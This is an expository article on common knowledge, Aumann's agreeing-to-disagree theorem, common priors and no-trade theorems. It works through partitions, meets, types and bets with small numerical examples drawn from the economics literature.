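# Common knowledge, no-trade theorems and betting tests of consistent beliefs

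## The model: states, information, beliefs and priors

People who have seen different things usually give different probabilities to the same event. Economists and game theorists ask when different information alone could explain such differences and when it could not. Aumann's *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) gave the subject its modern form by proving that two people who start from the same probabilities must end up with the same probability for an event if their final probabilities for it are common knowledge between them. Common knowledge is a demanding condition because it requires that both people know the figures, both know that both know them, and so on without end. In 1982 Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey extended the idea to markets, showing that traders who start from the same probabilities and have already divided their goods efficiently will not trade again merely because some of them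 receive private news.

Both results assume shared starting probabilities and derive a limit on what people can do. Morris (2020) recounts in *No Trade and Feasible Joint Posterior Beliefs* that he, Yossi Feinberg and Dov Samet each proved a converse in the 1990s. When there are finitely many possibilities, either everybody's beliefs come from a single starting distribution, or there is a bet from which everybody expects to gain, whatever each of them has learned. We can therefore test a set of beliefs by looking for either the distribution or the bet, using the same small model.

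### States, partitions and knowledge

A state is a complete description of how things are, including what each person knows. Exactly one state is actual. An event is a set of states. For example, the event "it rains" is the set of all states in which it rains.

*Three Variations on Money Pump, Common Prior, and Trade* (Hellman and Pintér, 2024) gives an example with five states and two people that is small enough to work by hand. To picture it, suppose a coin is hidden in one of five numbered boxes, and the state is the number of the box that holds it. Person 1 learns only whether the coin is in the first three boxes or the last two. Person 2 learns only whether it is in the first two boxes or the last three. Each knows what kind of hint the other received.

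A partition represents a person's information by dividing the states into cells. She knows which cell contains the true state but can't distinguish between states in the same cell. Person 1 has the cells {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5}, and person 2 has {1, 2} and {3, 4, 5}.

A person knows an event when her whole cell lies inside it. For example, the event {1, 2, 3} means that the coin is in one of the first three boxes. Person 1 knows it in states 1, 2 and 3. Person 2 knows it only in states 1 and 2, because in state 3 his cell is {3, 4, 5} and he cannot rule out boxes 4 and 5.

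The states in which person 2 knows an event also form an event, here {1, 2}, so we can ask whether person 1 knows that he knows. She never does, since neither of her cells fits inside {1, 2}. If the coin is in box 1, both people know that it is in one of the first three boxes. He knows that she knows this, because his cell {1, 2} lies inside the set of states where she knows it. She does not know that he knows, because for all she can tell the coin is in box 3, and then he would not know.

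Partitions idealise knowledge. Whatever a person knows is true, because her cell always contains the actual state. She also knows which things she knows and which she does not. *Common Knowledge*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, states these properties as axioms, and a person who satisfies all its axioms always has a partition. Real people are sometimes certain of falsehoods, and they overlook some possibilities altogether.

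The model also assumes that everyone knows everyone else's partition. Aumann argued that this does not restrict the model, because a state already describes how information reaches each person. If person 2 were unsure whether person 1 had received her hint, the modeller would represent this by splitting each state in two, one version with the hint and one without, and putting both versions in the same cell of person 2's partition.

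### The meet and common knowledge

Something can be known to everyone without being common knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of students who each know that the instructor will be late but think that no one else does. Once a student announces it aloud, it becomes common knowledge.

Aumann found a finite test for common knowledge that avoids checking an endless list of "she knows that he knows that she knows". The test uses the meet, which is the finest partition that is coarser than everyone's partition. An event is common knowledge in a state exactly when it contains the cell of the meet that includes that state.

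To compute the meet, start from any cell of anyone's partition. Add every cell, from any partition, that overlaps what you have so far, and repeat until nothing new overlaps. The result is one cell of the meet. If some states are left over, start again from a cell containing one of them.

In the five-box example, person 2's cell {1, 2} overlaps person 1's cell {1, 2, 3}, which adds state 3. Person 2's cell {3, 4, 5} contains state 3, which adds states 4 and 5. The meet therefore has a single cell containing all five states, so the only thing that is ever common knowledge between these two people about the coin is that it is in one of the boxes.

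Aumann showed why joining overlapping cells is equivalent to checking the endless list. Suppose again that the coin is in box 1. Person 1 knows an event only if it contains her cell {1, 2, 3}. She knows that person 2 knows it only if it also contains every cell of his that overlaps {1, 2, 3}, and both of his cells overlap it. Each further "knows that" adds the cells that overlap the set reached so far. In a finite model the set soon stops growing, and is then a cell of the meet.

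A meet often has several cells. *Notes on Common Knowledge* (Rasmusen, 2009) gives an example with seven states. Player Alpha's cells are {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5, 6, 7}, and player Beta's are {1, 3}, {2, 4} and {5, 6, 7}. Joining the cells that overlap gives a meet with the cells {1, 2, 3, 4} and {5, 6, 7}. In state 1 both players know the event {1, 2, 3, 7}, but it is not common knowledge because it leaves out state 4, which is in the same cell of the meet as state 1. The event {5, 6, 7} is common knowledge whenever it happens.

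The meet depends on who is in the group. Rasmusen's third player, Gamma, can tell states 1 to 4 apart but can't distinguish states 5, 6 and 7 from one another. The meet of Alpha's and Gamma's partitions is Alpha's partition, and the event {1, 2, 3, 7} is common knowledge between them in states 1 and 2.

### Types

A person's type is her probability distribution over the states, given the cell she is in; many authors call it her posterior. She must give probability 1 to her own cell and have the same type in every state of that cell, since she cannot tell those states apart. The states, together with everybody's partitions and types, make up a type space. John Harsanyi used types in the 1960s to model games whose players are unsure about one another, and some authors still start from lists of types rather than partitions. Morris notes that the two formulations are equivalent.

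Suppose both people initially give each box probability 1/5. Person 1 then learns that the coin is in the first three boxes. That cell had probability 3/5, so each of its states now has probability (1/5) ÷ (3/5) = 1/3. The other types are calculated the same way.

| Person | Cell | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | State 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {1, 2, 3} | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
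| 1 | {4, 5} | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | {1, 2} | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | {3, 4, 5} | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

### Priors and common priors

Suppose person 1 instead starts with probabilities (1/6, 1/6, 1/6, 1/4, 1/4). Her cells {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5} each have probability 1/2. Dividing the state probabilities by 1/2 gives 1/3 for each state in the first cell and 1/2 for each state in the second. These are the same types as in the table.

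So the two people could have started with different priors and still have current beliefs that a common prior could also have produced. We cannot tell which happened from what they now believe or which bets they would now accept. Hellman and Pintér conclude that the analysis should start with the types and define priors from them.

A prior for a person is a probability distribution that yields her types when one conditions it on her cells. Samet (1998), in *Common Priors and Separation of Convex Sets*, observed that a person's priors are exactly the weighted averages of her types. Person 1 shows how this works. Put weight w on her first type and 1 − w on her second, and the average is

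(w/3, w/3, w/3, (1 − w)/2, (1 − w)/2).

A weight of 3/5 gives the uniform distribution, and a weight of 1/2 gives her other starting point.

In general, her priors are exactly the weighted averages of her types. If p is a prior, it gives each state the probability of the state's cell times the probability that her type there gives the state. Summing over the cells shows that p is the average of her types, weighted by the probabilities of the cells. Conversely, any weighted average of her types is a prior. Each type puts all its probability on its own cell, so the average gives each cell the weight of its type, and conditioning on a cell with positive weight gives back its type. A cell with weight zero imposes no condition, because nobody can condition on an event of probability zero. In particular, each type is itself a prior.

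A prior must do more than give every event a probability between the lowest and highest that the person's types give it, as a counterexample from Hellman and Pintér shows. There are three states, and the person's cells are {1, 2} and {3}. In the first cell, she gives state 1 probability 0.9 and state 2 probability 0.1. The distribution (0.1, 0, 0.9) stays within the bounds for every event, but conditioning it on {1, 2} gives state 1 probability 1 instead of 0.9.

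A common prior is one distribution that is a prior for every person. In the five-box example, person 1's priors all give equal probability to states 1, 2 and 3, and equal probability to states 4 and 5. Person 2's priors all give equal probability to states 1 and 2, and equal probability to states 3, 4 and 5. A distribution with both properties must give all five states the same probability, so the uniform distribution is the only common prior. Person 1's alternative prior is not a prior for person 2, since it gives 1/6 to state 3 and 1/4 to state 4, which he considers equally likely.

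Changing one type can leave a common prior in place or rule it out. Suppose person 2, in the cell {3, 4, 5}, gives state 3 probability 1/2 and the other two states 1/4 each. The prior (1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/8, 1/8) produces all four types, even though the two people now seem further apart than before. Suppose instead that person 2 keeps the original type in {3, 4, 5} but, in the cell {1, 2}, gives state 1 probability 2/3 and state 2 probability 1/3. A common prior would have to make states 1 and 2 equally likely to match person 1's type, and state 1 twice as likely as state 2 to match person 2's, so both states must have probability zero. Person 1's type then requires state 3 to have probability zero too, and person 2's type in {3, 4, 5} requires the same of states 4 and 5. Since the probabilities in a prior must sum to 1, there is no common prior.

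A reader could not have told the harmless change from the fatal one by glancing at the types. Any test must determine, from the types alone, whether one prior could have produced them all. Samet (1998) poses the question in nearly this form in *Iterated Expectations and Common Priors*, because the analyst is interested in the players' present beliefs.

*How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information* (Bonanno and Nehring, 1996) distinguishes two readings of the model. In the first, there actually was an earlier stage when everybody had the same information, before private signals arrived. In the second, there was no such stage. People have only their present beliefs about the world and one another, and the states are a way of writing those beliefs down.

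### Bets and expected gains

A bet is a set of payments, one to each person, that depend on the state and sum to zero across people in every state. Some authors, including Hellman and Pintér, let the payments sum to less than zero, which wastes money. This difference doesn't matter, because the wasted money could go to one of the people betting.

A person's expected gain from a bet is the sum, over the states in her cell, of her payoff in each state times the probability her type assigns to that state. Suppose person 2 pays person 1 one dollar if the coin is in box 1 or box 2, person 1 pays person 2 one dollar if it is in box 3, and no money moves otherwise. In the cell {1, 2, 3} person 1 expects to gain (1 + 1 − 1)/3 = 1/3 of a dollar, and in {4, 5} she expects to gain nothing. Person 2 expects to lose a dollar in the cell {1, 2} and to gain a third of a dollar in {3, 4, 5}.

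In state 3, then, both people expect to gain from the same bet, even though their beliefs are consistent, since their types come from a common prior. Person 1 does not know that person 2 likes the bet, because he would refuse it in states 1 and 2, which she cannot rule out. If he accepts, she can work out that the coin is in box 3 and that she would lose a dollar. The betting tests therefore require that everyone expect to gain in every state, which makes the expected gain common knowledge.

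The tests also assume that people care only about money and are indifferent to risk, so that a person accepts a bet exactly when her expected gain is positive. Corrao and Morris (2021), in *Common priors, Duality, and No-Trade*, state the condition as preferences that are linear in money. Without it, a willingness to deal would reveal little about beliefs. A farmer and an insurer who agree exactly on the chance of hail will both sign a policy, because the farmer wants to shed a risk and the insurer can bear it. If neither were averse to risk, a zero-sum payment could attract both of them only if they assigned different probabilities.

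In his early work, Morris used "no betting" for the case without risk aversion and "no trade" for traders who may be risk-averse. Later authors use "no trade" for both. The older usage is worth keeping because the two results differ. No trade means that people at an efficient allocation do not exchange again after receiving private information, and no betting means that no zero-sum bet attracts everyone.

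Linearity in money also connects bets to priors. A person's expected payment under any of her priors is the average of her types' expected gains, weighted by the types' prior probabilities. Under the uniform prior, person 1's types have expected gains of 1/3 and 0 and probabilities 3/5 and 2/5, so person 1's expected payment is 1/5. Person 2's types have expected gains of −1 and 1/3 and probabilities 2/5 and 3/5, which gives −1/5. The two expected payments sum to zero because the payments sum to zero in every state, and the same is true of any bet under any common prior.

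## Checking whether two people can knowingly disagree

By Aumann's theorem, if two people's probabilities for an event are common knowledge and differ, their beliefs cannot have come from a common prior, unless that prior gave their situation probability zero. An analyst who has the partitions and types can check this in three steps.

1. Find the cell of the meet that contains the true state. Call it M.
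2. For each person, take every one of her cells that lies inside M and work out the probability that her type there gives to the event. If it is the same in all of these cells, her probability is common knowledge. If it varies, the theorem does not apply to this event and the check ends without a verdict.
3. If both people's probabilities are constant on M, compare them.

An analyst who does not know the true state can repeat the steps for each cell of the meet.

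Rasmusen's seven-state example can show both outcomes. Alpha's cells are {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5, 6, 7}, and Beta's are {1, 3}, {2, 4} and {5, 6, 7}. Suppose all seven states are equally likely, the event is {1, 4} and the true state is 1. Then M is {1, 2, 3, 4}. Alpha and Beta each give the event probability 1/2 in both of their cells inside M, so they agree.

Suppose instead that Beta gives state 1 probability 3/4 in the cell {1, 3} and state 4 probability 3/4 in the cell {2, 4}. Beta's probability for the event is then 3/4 throughout M, while Alpha's is still 1/2. Both probabilities are common knowledge. No common prior that gives M a positive probability could have produced these types.

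### Why the two probabilities must be equal

Let p be a common prior that gives M positive probability, let A be the event, and let q₁ be person 1's probability for A, which is the same in all of her cells inside M. The meet is coarser than her partition, so M consists of whole cells of hers that do not overlap. Call them P₁, P₂ and so on. Because her types come from p by conditioning, each of these cells satisfies

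p(A ∩ Pⱼ) = q₁ × p(Pⱼ).

A cell with prior probability zero satisfies the equation too, since both sides are zero. Adding the equations over all her cells in M gives

p(A ∩ M) = q₁ × p(M),

and dividing by p(M) shows that q₁ is the prior probability of A given M. Nothing in the argument depends on how person 1's cells divide M. Person 2's cells divide it differently, but the same addition shows that q₂ is also the prior probability of A given M, so q₁ = q₂.

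*Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner, 2021) describes an imaginary onlooker who knows only what is common knowledge between the two people. Her probability for the event is p(A | M). Once either person's probability is common knowledge, it must equal the onlooker's, whatever private evidence that person has.

Without the requirement that M have positive probability, two people could have a common prior and still openly disagree. In the altered example, suppose Alpha and Beta both give states 5, 6 and 7 probability 1/3 each when the true state is one of those three. The distribution that puts 1/3 on each of those states and nothing on the others is then a common prior, although the two openly disagree in states 1 to 4. Aumann excluded such cases by assuming that every set of states the two people could identify by pooling their information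 has positive prior probability.

### Knowing each other's probabilities is not enough

Aumann also gave an example in which two people with a common prior know each other's probabilities and still disagree. There are four equally likely states. Person 1's cells are {1, 2} and {3, 4}, and person 2's are {1, 2, 3} and {4}. The event is {1, 4}, and the true state is 1.

Person 1 gives the event probability 1/2 in both of her cells, so person 2 knows her figure. Person 2 gives it 1/3 in the cell {1, 2, 3} and 1 in the cell {4}. Person 1 has ruled out state 4, so she knows that his figure is 1/3. But he cannot rule out state 3, where she would consider state 4 possible and would not know whether his figure was 1/3 or 1. So he does not know that she knows his figure. The meet has a single cell containing all four states, and his figure varies across it, so the theorem does not apply.

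If the two people take turns announcing their probabilities, they reach agreement. Each announcement publicly rules out the states in which the speaker would have given a different number.

| Announcement | States not publicly ruled out | Person 1's cells | Person 2's cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1, 2, 3, 4 | {1, 2}, {3, 4} | {1, 2, 3}, {4} |
| Person 1: 1/2 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | {1, 2}, {3, 4} | {1, 2, 3}, {4} |
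| Person 2: 1/3 | 1, 2, 3 | {1, 2}, {3} | {1, 2, 3} |
| Person 1: 1/2 | 1, 2 | {1, 2} | {1, 2} |
| Person 2: 1/2 | 1, 2 | {1, 2} | {1, 2} |

Person 1's first announcement of 1/2 gives person 2 no information, because she would have said it in any state. His answer of 1/3 rules out state 4. She already knew that the state was not 4, but now this is common knowledge. If the state were 3, she would now know it and lower her probability to 0. When she repeats 1/2, person 2 can therefore rule out state 3 and move to 1/2 himself. He can draw this conclusion only because he knows her partition.

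Two people who give the same probability can also change it once they announce it. A forum review of *We Can't Disagree Forever* describes a coin that is equally likely to favour heads or tails and lands on its favoured side 90% of the time. Abigail and Benjamin each see one of two tosses, chosen at random, and neither knows which one the other saw. Both see heads, so both give probability 90% to the coin favouring heads. When Abigail announces her probability, Benjamin learns that she saw heads as well, possibly on the other toss, and he raises his to about 94%.

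### Talking until the probabilities agree

John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis studied such exchanges in *We Can't Disagree Forever* (1982). They restate the result in *Rational Dialogues* (2023). If two people share a common prior over finitely many states and keep announcing their current probabilities for an event, they eventually stop changing them, and at that point they agree. Each informative announcement splits a cell of the listener's information partition, and a finite set of states allows only finitely many splits. After the last split, each person can predict the other's next announcement, so both probabilities are common knowledge and, by Aumann's theorem, equal.

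Aumann's example was a coin whose chance of heads was equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. Two people each toss it once and privately get heads and tails. Their probabilities for heads on the next toss are 2/3 and 1/3. If they tell each other these probabilities, each can work out the other's toss, and both move to 1/2. Suppose instead that neither knows how many tosses the other made. A person who saw three heads in four tosses would also say 2/3, so the other person can't tell from that number how much evidence it is based on. Both should still revise their probabilities, and they may need to exchange them several more times, but they will eventually agree.

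For any number n, the 1982 paper has an example in which one person repeats one probability and the other repeats a different one for n rounds before they suddenly agree. *Rational Dialogues* proves that any finite sequence of alternating probabilities could be the start of an exchange between two people with a common prior, as long as nobody disputes a probability of 0 or 1. For example, both could say 1/4 twice and then both switch to 3/4. So a transcript of two people contradicting each other a hundred times does not rule out a common prior. To rule one out, an analyst would also need to know what each person could have learned.

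If near-agreement is enough, the exchange can be fairly short. Aaronson (2004), in *The Complexity of Agreement*, proved that two people reach expectations within ε of each other, with probability at least 1 − δ, after on the order of 1/(δε²) messages. The bound does not depend on how much either person knows, and holds even if each message is only two bits long.

Agreement reached this way can leave information unused. In the first version of the seven-state example, Alpha and Beta both keep saying 1/2, because neither learns anything from the other's figure. If they told each other their cells, {1, 2} and {1, 3}, they would know that the state was 1 and that the event {1, 4} had happened. Frongillo and colleagues describe the same structure with two private random bits. Each person sees one bit and gives probability 1/2 to the bits being different, although they would know the answer if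 they shared their bits.

According to the forum review, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis also proved that such cases are rare, and the review illustrates why with dice. Two people each roll a fair die in private, and each gives probability 1/6 to the numbers being the same. Announcing that figure reveals nothing about either roll. If the dice are slightly loaded, so that the six faces have different probabilities from 16.4% to 17.0%, each person's figure depends on what she rolled, and announcing it reveals the number. This rarity is less reassuring in practice, because rounding to whole percentages would hide most of those differences.

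Frongillo and colleagues found a condition under which people who nearly agree also have estimates close to the one their pooled information would give. Roughly, each person's information must be less useful to someone who already has the other's. The two random bits badly violate this condition, because one bit alone does not improve an estimate of whether they differ, but it gives the answer to someone who already has the other bit.

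### From probabilities to expected values

The proof also works for the expected value of any quantity that depends on the state, such as the price of a share next year. If person 1 expects the value m₁ in each of her cells inside M, then m₁ is also the expected value given M, because that is the average of her expected values in those cells, weighted by the cells' prior probabilities. The same holds for person 2's expected value m₂, so m₁ = m₂. The theorem about events is the special case in which the quantity is 1 where the event happens and 0 elsewhere. Pawlowitsch, Schrott and Toneian (2026), in *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems*, credit Lars Nielsen (1984) with extending the theorem to quantities when there may be infinitely many states. They also bound the gap between the two expected values when these are only nearly common knowledge.

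Averaging also rules out some disagreements even when neither person's exact expectation is common knowledge. Suppose person 1 expects at least a in each of her cells inside M, and person 2 expects less than a in each of his. Averaging over her cells makes the expected value given M at least a, but averaging over his makes it less than a. This is a contradiction, so with a common prior it can never be common knowledge that she expects at least a and he expects less.

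In a bet between two people, the quantity is the payment from person 2 to person 1, which is negative when person 1 pays, and a is zero. Person 1 expects to gain when her expectation of the payment is above zero, and person 2 expects to gain when his is below zero. It therefore cannot be common knowledge that both expect to gain.

Common knowledge that two people's expectations differ does not show that their beliefs are inconsistent unless it is also common knowledge whose expectation is higher. Bonanno and Nehring's *Agreeing to Disagree: A Survey* (1997) gives an example in which a quantity is equally likely to be worth 1 or 3. Person 1 learns nothing and expects 2. Person 2 learns the value and so expects either 1 or 3. It is common knowledge that their expectations differ, but not whose is higher. If Person 1 knew that Person 2 was willing to sell at 2, she would learn that the quantity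 was worth 1.

### How the assumptions can fail

Without a common prior, the proof still shows that each person's probability equals her own prior probability for the event given M, but the two probabilities need not match. Hellman (2007), in *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors*, singles out one prior for each of two people and proves that, when their expected values are common knowledge, the difference between them equals the difference between the expected values under those two priors.

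Aumann noted that people who respect each other's opinions often disagree strongly. He did not consider this conclusive evidence against common priors, because people may also disagree when they suspect each other of systematic errors in calculating probabilities.

Such an error can create an open disagreement between people who started from the same probabilities. In an example from Hellman's *Deludedly Agreeing to Agree* (2013), three states are equally likely. Person 1 learns nothing. Person 2 mistakenly rules out state 1, whatever the true state is, and splits his probability between the other two. She gives the event {1, 2} probability 2/3 and he gives it 1/2, and both are certain of these figures, certain that the other is certain, and so on. No common prior yields these types by conditioning, so they would correctly fail a check for one. But the types alone are not enough to tell whether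 the two started from different probabilities or one of them processed information badly.

Errors can also spread when people learn from each other. Hellman describes two traders, Anne and Bob, and an event that would make a share worth buying. Bob relies on a faulty device and buys when his actual signal should have made him sell. Anne would have been right to sell based on her own information. But she assumes that Bob has read his signal properly, infers from his purchase that the event has happened, and starts buying too, so they end up agreeing on the wrong trade.

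The sum in the proof also requires that a person's cells do not overlap. Lederman's *Agreement and Equilibrium with Minimal Introspection* gives a counterexample with three equally likely states. Person 1 considers states 1 and 2 possible when the state is 1 or 2, and states 2 and 3 possible when the state is 3. She never rules out the true state, but in state 3 she fails to notice that she would have ruled out state 3 if the state were 2. She gives the event {2} probability 1/2 in every state. Person 2 learns nothing and gives it 1/3, so they knowingly disagree despite their common prior. The proof fails because state 2 belongs to both of Person 1's cells, so the sum counts it twice.

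The theorem can still hold without partitions. Bonanno and Nehring report that Samet (1990) extended it to people who may not realise that they do not know something, provided that whatever they know is true and they know that they know it.

Replacing knowledge with certainty (probability 1) causes problems when some cells have prior probability zero. Yang and Brandenburger (2026), in *Conditional Probability Spaces and the Structure of Agreement*, give an example with four states and a common prior that puts all its probability on state 4. Alice learns whether the state is in {1, 4} or {2, 3}, and Bob learns whether it is in {1, 2, 3} or {4}. The prior doesn't restrict Alice's beliefs in {2, 3} or Bob's in {1, 2, 3}, so suppose that in those cells Alice is certain of state 2 and Bob is certain of state 3.

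If the state is 2 or 3, Alice gives state 2 probability 1 and Bob gives it probability 0. Each is certain of the other's probability, certain that the other is certain, and so on. These probabilities are not common knowledge, because the meet has only one cell and Alice would give state 2 probability 0 in states 1 and 4. Yang and Brandenburger recover agreement by treating anything a person is certain of as part of that person's information, and requiring that the two have the same probabilities whenever they have the same information.

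### A necessary condition

With those assumptions in place, a disagreement that is common knowledge rules out any common prior that gives M positive probability. Lehrer and Samet (2014), in *Belief consistency and trade consistency*, therefore call the absence of such disagreements a necessary condition for a common prior. The five-box example shows that it is not sufficient. The change to person 2's type in the cell {1, 2} left the two people without a common prior, yet they pass the check for every event. Person 1's probability for any event is a multiple of 1/3 in one cell and a multiple of 1/2 in the other, so it is common knowledge only when it is 0 or 1. The event then contains no boxes or all of them, so person 2 cannot disagree.

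## Checking whether a proposed trade will be refused

Suppose a grain trader receives a confidential report on the state of the crop months before the harvest. In *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, Milgrom and Stokey (1982) show that under their conditions she cannot profit by using the report to speculate in grain futures, because nobody who understands the situation will take the other side of the deal. Aumann's theorem already implies that two people with a common prior cannot have common knowledge that both expect to gain from a bet. Milgrom and Stokey extend this conclusion to any number of traders, who may dislike risk, own different goods and even disagree about how likely a good harvest is.

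Their model splits each state into two parts. One part covers facts that can change what people own or how much they value it, such as the size of the harvest. The other covers signals, such as the report, which may be evidence about the harvest but don't make anyone richer or poorer by themselves. A trade specifies what each person gives and receives for each possible harvest.

### Four conditions for refusal

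An analyst who wants to know whether a group will refuse a proposed trade can check four conditions.

1. Nobody in the group likes risk for its own sake. Everyone is either averse to risk or indifferent to it.
2. Before the news arrived, the allocation of goods was Pareto-optimal. No trade that depended only on the facts that matter could have made one person better off, judged by her own prior, without making someone else worse off.
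3. The group's beliefs are concordant. Given the facts that matter, everyone assigns the same probability to each signal.
4. When they trade, it is common knowledge that the trade is feasible and that each person likes it at least as much as not trading.

If all four conditions hold, everyone is indifferent between the trade and no trade. If everyone is strictly risk-averse, the only trade that meets them is one in which nothing changes hands. The economist Milton Harris named the result the Groucho Marx theorem, after the comedian's joke that he would never join a club that would have him as a member.

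The second condition removes every reason to trade except the hope of a good bet, because people who could already buy and sell claims on each possible harvest have insured themselves as far as they want to. The fourth condition comes from the assumption of rational expectations, under which people draw correct conclusions from prices and from one another's behaviour. Milgrom and Stokey argue that the trade is then common knowledge at the equilibrium of any voluntary trading process, so the theorem covers haggling and auctions as well as competitive markets. They also assume that there are finitely many states and that everyone gives each of them a positive prior probability, so no cell of the meet has probability zero.

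Concordance is weaker than a common prior because it lets people disagree about the facts. Suppose a pessimist gives a poor harvest probability 1/2 and an optimist gives it 1/5, but both think a report of blight appears in 60% of poor years and 20% of good ones. If both read such a report, each triples the odds of a poor harvest. The pessimist moves from 1:1 to 3:1 and the optimist from 1:4 to 3:4, so the pessimist's odds are four times the optimist's both before and after the report. If the two had already traded claims on the harvest until neither could gain from trading more, the report gives them no reason to trade again, because it raises the relative value of a poor-harvest claim by the same factor for both.

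People need to agree on even less when everyone sees the signal. For traders with concave, differentiable utility functions, Milgrom and Stokey state that public news causes no further trade exactly when everyone agrees how many times more likely the signal is under one set of facts than under another. A third person who expected blight reports in 30% of poor years and 10% of good ones would also triple the odds of a poor year on seeing a report.

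An example in Morris (2009), in *Trade and Information*, has the opposite pattern. Alice and Bob both think that two outcomes, high and low, are equally likely. Alice will see a signal that she believes is right three times in four, while Bob believes it is right only two times in three, so their beliefs are not concordant. Alice offers to predict the outcome, receiving $24 from Bob if she is right and paying him $60 if she is wrong. She expects to gain 3/4 × 24 − 1/4 × 60 = 3 dollars, and Bob expects to gain 1/3 × 60 − 2/3 × 24 = 4 dollars. If they know each other's opinions of the signal, it is common knowledge that both expect to gain, and they bet. An analyst predicting whether news will cause trade therefore needs to ask whether people agree on what the news means, even if they agree on everything else.

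### Why people would have made the trade already

Milgrom and Stokey prove the theorem by showing that any trade people accept after the news would have been an improvement before it. Suppose it is common knowledge that a trade is feasible and that nobody expects to lose by it. Suppose also that one person expects to gain. Let M be the cell of the meet that contains the true state.

Before the news arrives, people could plan to carry out the trade if the state turns out to be in M and otherwise do nothing. M consists of whole cells of each person's partition. Each person likes the trade at least as much as no trade in each of her cells in M, so she also does on average over M. Outside M the plan changes nothing. Judged by the priors, the plan therefore leaves nobody worse off and one person better off.

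This does not yet contradict the second condition, because the plan depends on signals as well as the harvest, and the allocation was optimal only relative to trades that depend on the harvest alone. So we replace the plan with a simpler one, in which people carry out a fraction of the trade equal to the probability of M given the harvest. If M has probability 0.4 when the harvest is poor, they exchange 40% of the agreed amounts in a poor year, whatever the signals were.

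Concordant beliefs matter because they lead everyone to calculate the same fraction for each harvest, so what one person gives up is still what another receives. If the seller thought that M had probability 0.4 and the buyer thought 0.6, the plan that suited the seller would not match the plan that suited the buyer. Attitudes to risk matter too. The new plan replaces a gamble between the whole trade and nothing with its average, and people who dislike risk or are indifferent to it do not object to that.

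The result would be a trade that depends only on the harvest, harms nobody and benefits someone, which is impossible because the initial allocation was Pareto-optimal. So nobody can expect to gain from the original trade. If people are strictly averse to risk and the trade is not empty, they would do even better by carrying out half of this simpler trade, which again contradicts Pareto-optimality.

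### A bet that unravels

The proof requires acceptance to be common knowledge. Milgrom and Stokey show what can happen without common knowledge in an example with two possible outcomes and five possible signals. In the proposed bet, person 1 wins one dollar from person 2 if outcome 1 occurs and loses one dollar to person 2 if outcome 2 occurs. Both start from the prior in the first columns of the table below. Person 1 learns only whether the signal is in {1, 2}, {3, 4} or {5}, and person 2 learns only whether it is in {1}, {2, 3} or {4, 5}.

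| Signal | Prior probability with outcome 1 | Prior probability with outcome 2 | Person 1's chance of winning, given her cell | Person 2's chance of winning, given his cell | Person 1's chance of winning, given the exact signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 5/9 | 1/5 | 4/5 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 5/9 | 2/3 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 2/3 | 5/9 | 3/4 |
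| 5 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 1/5 | 5/9 | 1/5 |

Suppose the signal is 3. Person 1 knows that it is 3 or 4. The probability that the signal is 3 or 4 is 0.30, and the probability that this happens and the outcome is 1 is 0.20, so she gives herself a 2/3 chance of winning. Person 2 knows that the signal is 2 or 3, and by the same calculation he also gives himself a 2/3 chance. If neither thinks about the other, both accept, and each expects to gain a third of a dollar.

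Both people still accept the bet after one round of reasoning about each other. Person 1 considers what a naive person 2 would do if the signal were 3 or 4. He would think his chance of winning was 2/3 at signal 3 and 5/9 at signal 4, so he would accept either way. His acceptance gives her no new information, so she accepts. Person 2 reasons the same way about her and also accepts.

With rational expectations, refusals start at the extreme signals and spread inwards. At signal 1, person 2 knows the signal exactly and refuses, because he would win only one time in five. Person 1, in the cell {1, 2}, therefore realises that he could accept only at signal 2, where she would win one time in four, so she refuses. At the other end, person 1 refuses at signal 5. Person 2, in the cell {4, 5}, realises that she could accept only at signal 4, where he would win one time in four, so he refuses too.

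That leaves the cells {3, 4} and {2, 3}. Person 1 now knows that person 2 refuses at signal 4, so the bet can take effect only at signal 3, where each has an even chance. If both are risk-neutral, they may bet, but neither expects to gain. If they are even slightly risk-averse, both refuse.

At signal 3, each person knows that a naive version of the other would accept. But person 1 cannot exclude signal 4, where person 2 would consider signal 5 possible and would not know whether she would accept. So she does not know that he knows she would accept. Their willingness to bet is therefore not common knowledge, which is why naive reasoning does not rule out the bet.

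In *Don't Bet on It* (1983), Geanakoplos and Sebenius studied the pure betting version of the problem, which has no goods or prices. Two people with different probabilities for an event can design a bet from which each expects to gain, but they may reveal the basis for their probabilities while negotiating it.

The example shows this if both people say simultaneously whether they want the bet and are then asked again. If both say yes, person 1 has publicly ruled out signal 5 and person 2 has publicly ruled out signal 1. If the signal were 2, person 1 would now know it and say no, and if it were 4, person 2 would. If both say yes again, only signal 3 remains, and neither expects to gain any longer.

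Jean Tirole reached a similar conclusion for asset markets in *On the Possibility of Speculation under Rational Expectations* (1982), published the same year as Milgrom and Stokey's result. He considers a market in which traders' gains and losses sum to zero, everyone has the same prior and nobody needs the market for insurance. Everyone sees the price, so the averaging argument applies to the set of states compatible with that price. Each trader could have stayed out, so none of them expects a loss. Their average gains given the price sum to zero, so none of them expects a gain either. Risk-averse traders therefore do not trade, and risk-neutral traders may trade but expect no gain.

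Tirole illustrates this with a seminar speaker who states a proposition and offers to bet on it. Listeners with no information won't bet against someone who has studied the question, so only listeners with a counterexample in mind will accept. The speaker can work this out and withdraws the offer.

### What a change in prices reveals

Prices can move after the news even though nobody trades. Milgrom and Stokey prove that if markets reopen after the signals arrive, there is always an equilibrium in which the new prices reveal everything the traders collectively know. The new price of a claim on an outcome is the old price multiplied by the joint probability of the signals given that outcome.

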